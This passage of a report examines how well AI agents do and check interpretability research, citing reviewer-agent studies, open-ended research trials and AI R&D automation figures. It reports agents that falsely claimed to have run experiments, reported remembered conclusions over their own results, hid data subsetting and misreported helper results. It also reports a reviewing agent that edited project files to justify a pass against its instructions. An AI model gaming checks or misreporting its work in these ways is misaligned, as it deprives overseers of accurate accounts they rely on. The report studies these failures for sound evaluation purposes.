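Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads in a circuit, a program swaps the weights that determine where the heads attend and measures how much the predictions change. It then does the same with the weights that determine what the heads write. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes.

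A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. If *a* is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group, its score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A head with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.15 scores 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33. If the two distances were swapped, it would score −0.33. The table gives the average score over all heads in each circuit for the five tasks the team tested.

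| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, but neither was consistently better. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published groups. On the fifth, IOI in Pythia-160M, there was almost no relationship.

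Scores varied a lot between runs, and the team suggests using the test to pick the best run. The agent's best grouping scored higher than the published one on three tasks, but the team made 15 groupings per task, and the highest of 15 noisy scores is often partly luck.

The test is also limited to attention heads, and it checks the groups but not their descriptions, so an agent could group all the Name Movers together and still misdescribe what they do. Two heads that barely affect the output would appear close to each other, because swapping them would change little regardless of what they do. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and say it does not solve all the problems they found.

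### Rerunning whole projects

Chenhao Tan's group checks more of the project. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, present MechEvalAgent, the reviewing agent that Tan had described in his talk. It runs on Claude Code and receives a project's plan, code, data and report. It then completes a pass-or-fail checklist based on three criteria:

- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
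- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and a second attempt gives the same results, to within 5%.
- **Generalizability:** whether the finding also holds for at least one new model or new example, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

For the second attempt, a fresh copy of the model gets the plan and the code but not the report, because it might otherwise copy the reported conclusions regardless of its own results. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results.

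Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects. Agents had done 20 of them, half repeating known studies and half exploring open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published human projects. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. Human work did only slightly better overall, passing 79% of checklist items compared with 75% to 76% for the agents. The biggest difference was in reporting uncertainty, such as with error bars, which 60% of the human projects did and none of the agent projects did.

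The agents' reports were sometimes wrong about their own work. Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none, and others that claimed causal evidence from checks that were not causal. One agent "validated" a circuit only by checking whether each component was on a list the agent had been given. Another agent, repeating the IOI study, wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents remember the published conclusion and report it regardless of what they find.

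Reading the report would not expose most of these faults. In a study of acronyms, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without reporting this. When Bai and colleagues let MechEvalAgent read only the reports, or read the code without running it, its agreement with human reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45% on average, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each item.

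### What people and the reviewing agent missed

Three of the paper's authors did the human reviews, with one person reviewing each project. Together they found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the people had missed. If all of them are real, there were at least 138 failures, of which people found 63% and the agent 86%. We can also estimate how many both missed. If people and the agent had searched independently, the likely total would be

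87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153,

so about 15 failures would remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for a person to see may also be hard for an agent.

Some of the 51 extra failures may not be serious, or even real. People and the agent disagreed most often about whether code was redundant, which has little to do with whether a finding is true. Bai and colleagues also ran each review three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. If a single run wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in three independent runs is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. Requiring two of the three runs to agree raised the overall agreement with people to 89%. The human reviewers rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were judging their own system.

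The 20 failures that only people found often depended on context. In one project, an agent reported that a neuron had an effect of +0.13 across a whole task, but the figure came from translation alone. MechEvalAgent missed this error, which a person caught. MechEvalAgent could also be too lenient. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions and limits on file access mostly stopped the editing. It also tended to play down negative evidence when the checklist was ambiguous.

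### Two open-ended projects

A project can pass every item on such a checklist and still be poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents against a higher standard. They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and graphics processors for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

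Both projects were close to interpretability but not part of it. The first was to investigate whether researchers can break down and control a language model's personality by changing its weights. The second was to find a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is becoming less accurate on new data. The agent on the second project had white-box access, and its method was supposed to use something specific to that kind of model.

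The agents did all the engineering, including fixing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

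The other agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Rerunning the experiments would not have exposed the mistake, because the results could have been reproducible. The Kirgis team found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time.

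AI reviewers also noticed many of the problems that the human experts raised. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. We can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, since it saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

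Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the study's design and interpretation. When they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the failures recurred. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they plan to use newer models in later experiments.

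### How much easier checking is in interpretability

Interpretability findings are easier to check than laboratory findings. If a biologist cannot repeat a result, the cause might be a different batch of cells or a small difference in technique. An interpretability reviewer can download the same weights, run the same code and often find the exact line where the report and the experiment differ. Bai and colleagues still found a high failure rate, because packages go out of date and researchers leave out files, but an agent can fix or at least report those problems.

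Rerunning an experiment helps most with checking what a researcher did. It can reveal a missing ablation or a number calculated from part of the data. It helps less with judging whether the researcher tested the right alternative, or whether six failed attempts justify a general conclusion. MechEvalAgent sometimes passed a finding as generalizable because early layers did broadly the same thing in another model, but the human reviewers considered this evidence too weak. Tan notes that human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a study to generalize.

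### Human review as the limit

People will probably become the bottleneck if they have to check every project. In the study by Bai and colleagues, a human review took 2.2 hours on average. If agents finished 1,000 projects a week, reviewing them would take 2,200 hours, which is the work of 55 full-time reviewers. MechEvalAgent usually reviewed an agent's project in less than 30 minutes, and developers can run as many copies of it as they can afford.

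People could then review a random sample of the projects that the reviewing agent passed. If they checked 50 and found no serious faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the passed projects were faulty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). To bring that limit down to 1%, they would have to check about 300, which would take 660 hours. The calculation also assumes that people notice every fault in the projects they check, but the reviewers in this study missed more than a third of the known faults.

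If a company uses a finding to decide that a model is safe, people would have to review that finding in full, along with any earlier results it depends on. Checking only a sample of the findings is not enough in that case.

A full review also takes longer than a checklist. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading work in this depth takes experts on the question several days. At two working days each, reviewing 1,000 projects a week would take 400 full-time experts. Agents already do reruns fairly well, but automating them would still leave people with the slower job of deciding whether the research answers its question. People could reduce this workload by asking agents for fewer and better projects, or by developing AI reviewers that they trust to make the same judgments.

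Researchers need a way to test such a reviewer before they can trust it, but Tan says his group does not yet know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent. Agreement with people is an imperfect standard because people miss so much. Using the same model as both researcher and reviewer is also risky because the two may share blind spots. Bai and colleagues suggest combining different models. Researchers could also test a reviewer by planting faults in sound projects, much as they plant hidden objectives in models, and counting how many faults it finds and how many sound projects it wrongly rejects. Tan thinks interpretability would be a good place to study deliberate sabotage by research agents. Sabotage is harder to imitate because the people planting the faults would have to think of the tricks a capable agent might use.

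## Evidence on which research is being automated faster

The best evidence on whether interpretability is being automated faster than other fields would be a record of how much AI had sped up each field over the same period, but nobody seems to have published one. AI companies have released figures for single tasks or for their research and development (R&D) as a whole, and they measured most of these themselves. The table lists the main figures, none of which is for interpretability alone.

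| Figure | Who measured it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training code made 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026 | Anthropic | One programming task with a fixed test |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D in August 2026 | Anthropic | The company's AI R&D |
| An "automated research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI | Well-defined tasks of a few days |
| Progress 1.9 times as fast by October 2026 | METR, with Anthropic's data | Models' benchmark scores |
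| 97% of a performance gap closed by agents and 23% by people, April 2026 | Anthropic | One alignment problem |
| 26% to 96% of a safety gap closed, 2026 | Anthropic | Ten alignment failures |

### Making training code faster

The steepest rise is in a capabilities engineering task. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times.

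Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The starting point also mattered in METR's test of a similar skill, where even the best models gained little on code that volunteers had already optimised. Comparisons between models, and between models and people, are more informative than the multiple because they all concern the same task.

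This is a capabilities test, but interpretability researchers also train networks when they make sparse autoencoders, so an agent that can speed up one kind of training code can probably speed up the other. General coding skills also apply to both fields. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and interpretability researchers can use the same coding agents as everyone else.

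### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers much more of the work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists over sixty research tasks and rates how far AI automates each, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective.

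Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, with roughly two-thirds at level 3. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work is risky.

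The 26% is a share of the work, and the speed-up it implies depends on how much of researchers' time those tasks took. If they took 26% of the time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Help with the level 3 tasks would raise this figure, and time spent supervising Claude would lower it.

The index probably includes some safety research as well as capabilities work, because Anthropic counts safety work as part of AI R&D when it reports how it uses computing power. Press accounts of the index give no separate figure for interpretability. Epoch AI's list would not provide one directly either, because it groups tasks by stage of the research cycle, such as running experiments, rather than by field.

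OpenAI has made a broader claim with less detail. In *Research acceleration*, a post from early September 2026, it said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people choosing the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Such an intern could presumably do the easiest interpretability projects in Hobbhahn's ranking, such as testing autoencoder variants.

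### How much faster the work goes

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that by October, some employees answering informal Slack polls thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

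There are good reasons to distrust such answers. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its case on automated R&D, which relied partly on an earlier staff survey. The survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

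METR estimated from Anthropic's own set of benchmarks that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the only outside measurement in the table. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to results from unreleased models, data on computing power and interviews with staff. Diario Popular reports that METR did not think growth in computing power explained the acceleration. METR tentatively credited 80% to AI. If that means 80% of the additional 0.9, AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

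Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the research by an amount that is hard to determine. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

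If personal output rises fourfold, progress could easily rise much less, because other steps become the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents across Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. Goodfire's interpretability researchers ran into the same limit.

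METR's estimate tracks how capable Anthropic's models are. An interpretability team could become ten times as fast without changing the estimate much, unless its findings helped to train better models. The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence about capabilities research, but it provides no comparable figure for interpretability.

### Choosing the next step

The routine parts of research may be speeding up in every field, so which field moves faster could depend on judgement. Anthropic tested one form of judgement, choosing the next step, on 129 moments from real research sessions. In each, a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, took an unhelpful detour. Claude models saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better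 than the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposal 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

These were moments when people had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If those two rates apply to Mythos Preview, its suggestions would be better than researchers' overall only if researchers went wrong at a fraction *q* of moments such that

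0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) > 0.5,

or *q* > 0.68. Most researchers presumably do better than that. An assistant could still be valuable if it spotted a detour early, but the researcher would have to know when to follow its advice.

This kind of investigation resembles interpretability more than the training-code test does. Wang and colleagues similarly had to work out what to test next when knocking out the Name Movers had little effect. The improvement from 51% to 64% is therefore encouraging for automating the harder part of interpretability, although Claude again judged Claude's performance.

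### Alignment research with a number to improve

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, also measured how well people did. The floor is the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score is

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

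Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, the researchers' method would reach 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%.

The agents had far more time than the two people. If each person worked a 40-hour week, together they spent 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. They might have improved their result with as many attempts as the agents had. But the agents' work cost only about $22.50 an hour, so a company can afford to give them the extra time.

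People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The 97% was measured on the small version of the problem, and the winning result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have fitted their methods too closely to the test, or the methods may work less well on larger models. The wide range of results on the ten alignment failures suggests that having a score to improve does not guarantee a large improvement.

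Some interpretability tasks have the same structure, with a known answer and room to improve:

- **Finding a planted circuit:** In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the best method closed (0.81 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44) ≈ 66% of the gap between random rankings and a perfect score.
- **Finding a planted behaviour:** In AuditBench, the white-box tools other than honesty steering closed on average only about 5% of the gap between chat alone and a perfect score.
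- **Training autoencoders:** A program can measure how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations with a given number of active features.

Agents could work on all three much as they worked on weak-to-strong training. The low figure for white-box tools in AuditBench suggests that much is left to find. But the weak-to-strong result suggests that methods that succeed on planted circuits may not work on ordinary models. Google DeepMind's team also found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better understanding.

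The two alignment studies are good evidence that agents can do safety research when the results can be scored reliably. They support the argument that interpretability will be automated early only for tasks like these three. Explaining an unfamiliar behaviour has no known performance ceiling, because there is no known correct explanation to compare against.

### What AI researchers expect

Interviews could in principle fill the gap, since researchers see how AI affects different kinds of work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies, in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked about AI research as a whole and did not ask anyone to rank its subfields.

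The answers are indirect evidence on this question. Seventeen participants expected AI to help with programming first and then become more autonomous. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the difficulty is validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling good ones from bad. One participant argued that to improve itself, a model first has to be able to evaluate and rank its own answers, and that the limit on human time "will drop out" once it can. If these participants are right, any field in which AI can reliably check its own results should speed up early, whether or not the field's purpose is safety.

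Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. This fits Heimersheim's suggestion that interpretability might have an advantage because it needs less hardware, although the participants were discussing AI research in general. One PhD student expected slower progress in biology and drug discovery, where validating a result can take months or years of laboratory work.

In the study, interpretability comes up mainly as something people could lose. One researcher at a leading company described three developments that would be major milestones: a model whose workings nobody can understand at all, a model that no longer reasons in a form people can read, and a model whose achievements people cannot understand even when the model explains them as well as it can.

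Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the counts do not represent the whole profession. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Participants thought this was partly because the companies see recent progress more closely and partly because they have an incentive to exaggerate. Most of the results in the table came after the interviews.

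### Indirect comparisons between fields

Mint reports that, in one week in July 2026, safety work at Anthropic received about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D, but about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven AI R&D. If the AI-driven work is part of the total, these figures roughly imply that the AI-driven share was 2.1 times as high for safety as for the rest of Anthropic's research. For example, if the total was 1,000 units and AI-driven research used 300 of them, safety would have 60 units, 36 of them AI-driven (60%), and other research would have 940 units, 264 of them AI-driven (28%). The ratio is the same whatever number replaces 300.

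This might mean that Anthropic's safety researchers have handed more of their experiments to AI than its capabilities researchers have. Alternatively, a few large training runs launched by people could use most of the computing power for capabilities research and make the AI-driven share look small. Ghaffary describes the 6% to 12% as going towards safety monitoring. If much of it did, the higher share in AI-driven work may partly reflect the computing power used to monitor the agents, since a monitor checks all their actions. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, also reports Anthropic's warning that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, because some safety research takes a lot of time but little computing power. Interpretability experiments on small models are an example.

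Comparisons with other sciences are clearer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* that Anthropic classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. AI and machine-learning researchers make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2% of the research sessions in Claude Code, almost 13 times their share. This supports the modest claim that AI research, which includes interpretability, is adopting AI earlier than most sciences. But the data measure use, which can include a lot of unsuccessful work.

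The tasks in those sessions also fit the view that AI takes over routine work first. Data analysis made up 48.1% of research sessions in Claude Code, but researchers in general spend 27.6% of their time on it. Forming ideas and hypotheses made up 2.1% of the sessions but takes 7.1% of researchers' time. Researchers may prefer to do that part themselves, so the gap does not prove that Claude is bad at it.

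Anthropic's classification recorded the research subfield as well as the task, so the company could probably report interpretability separately. Figures for each field over the same months, showing how much work AI led and how long comparable projects took, would be far more direct evidence than any existing series.
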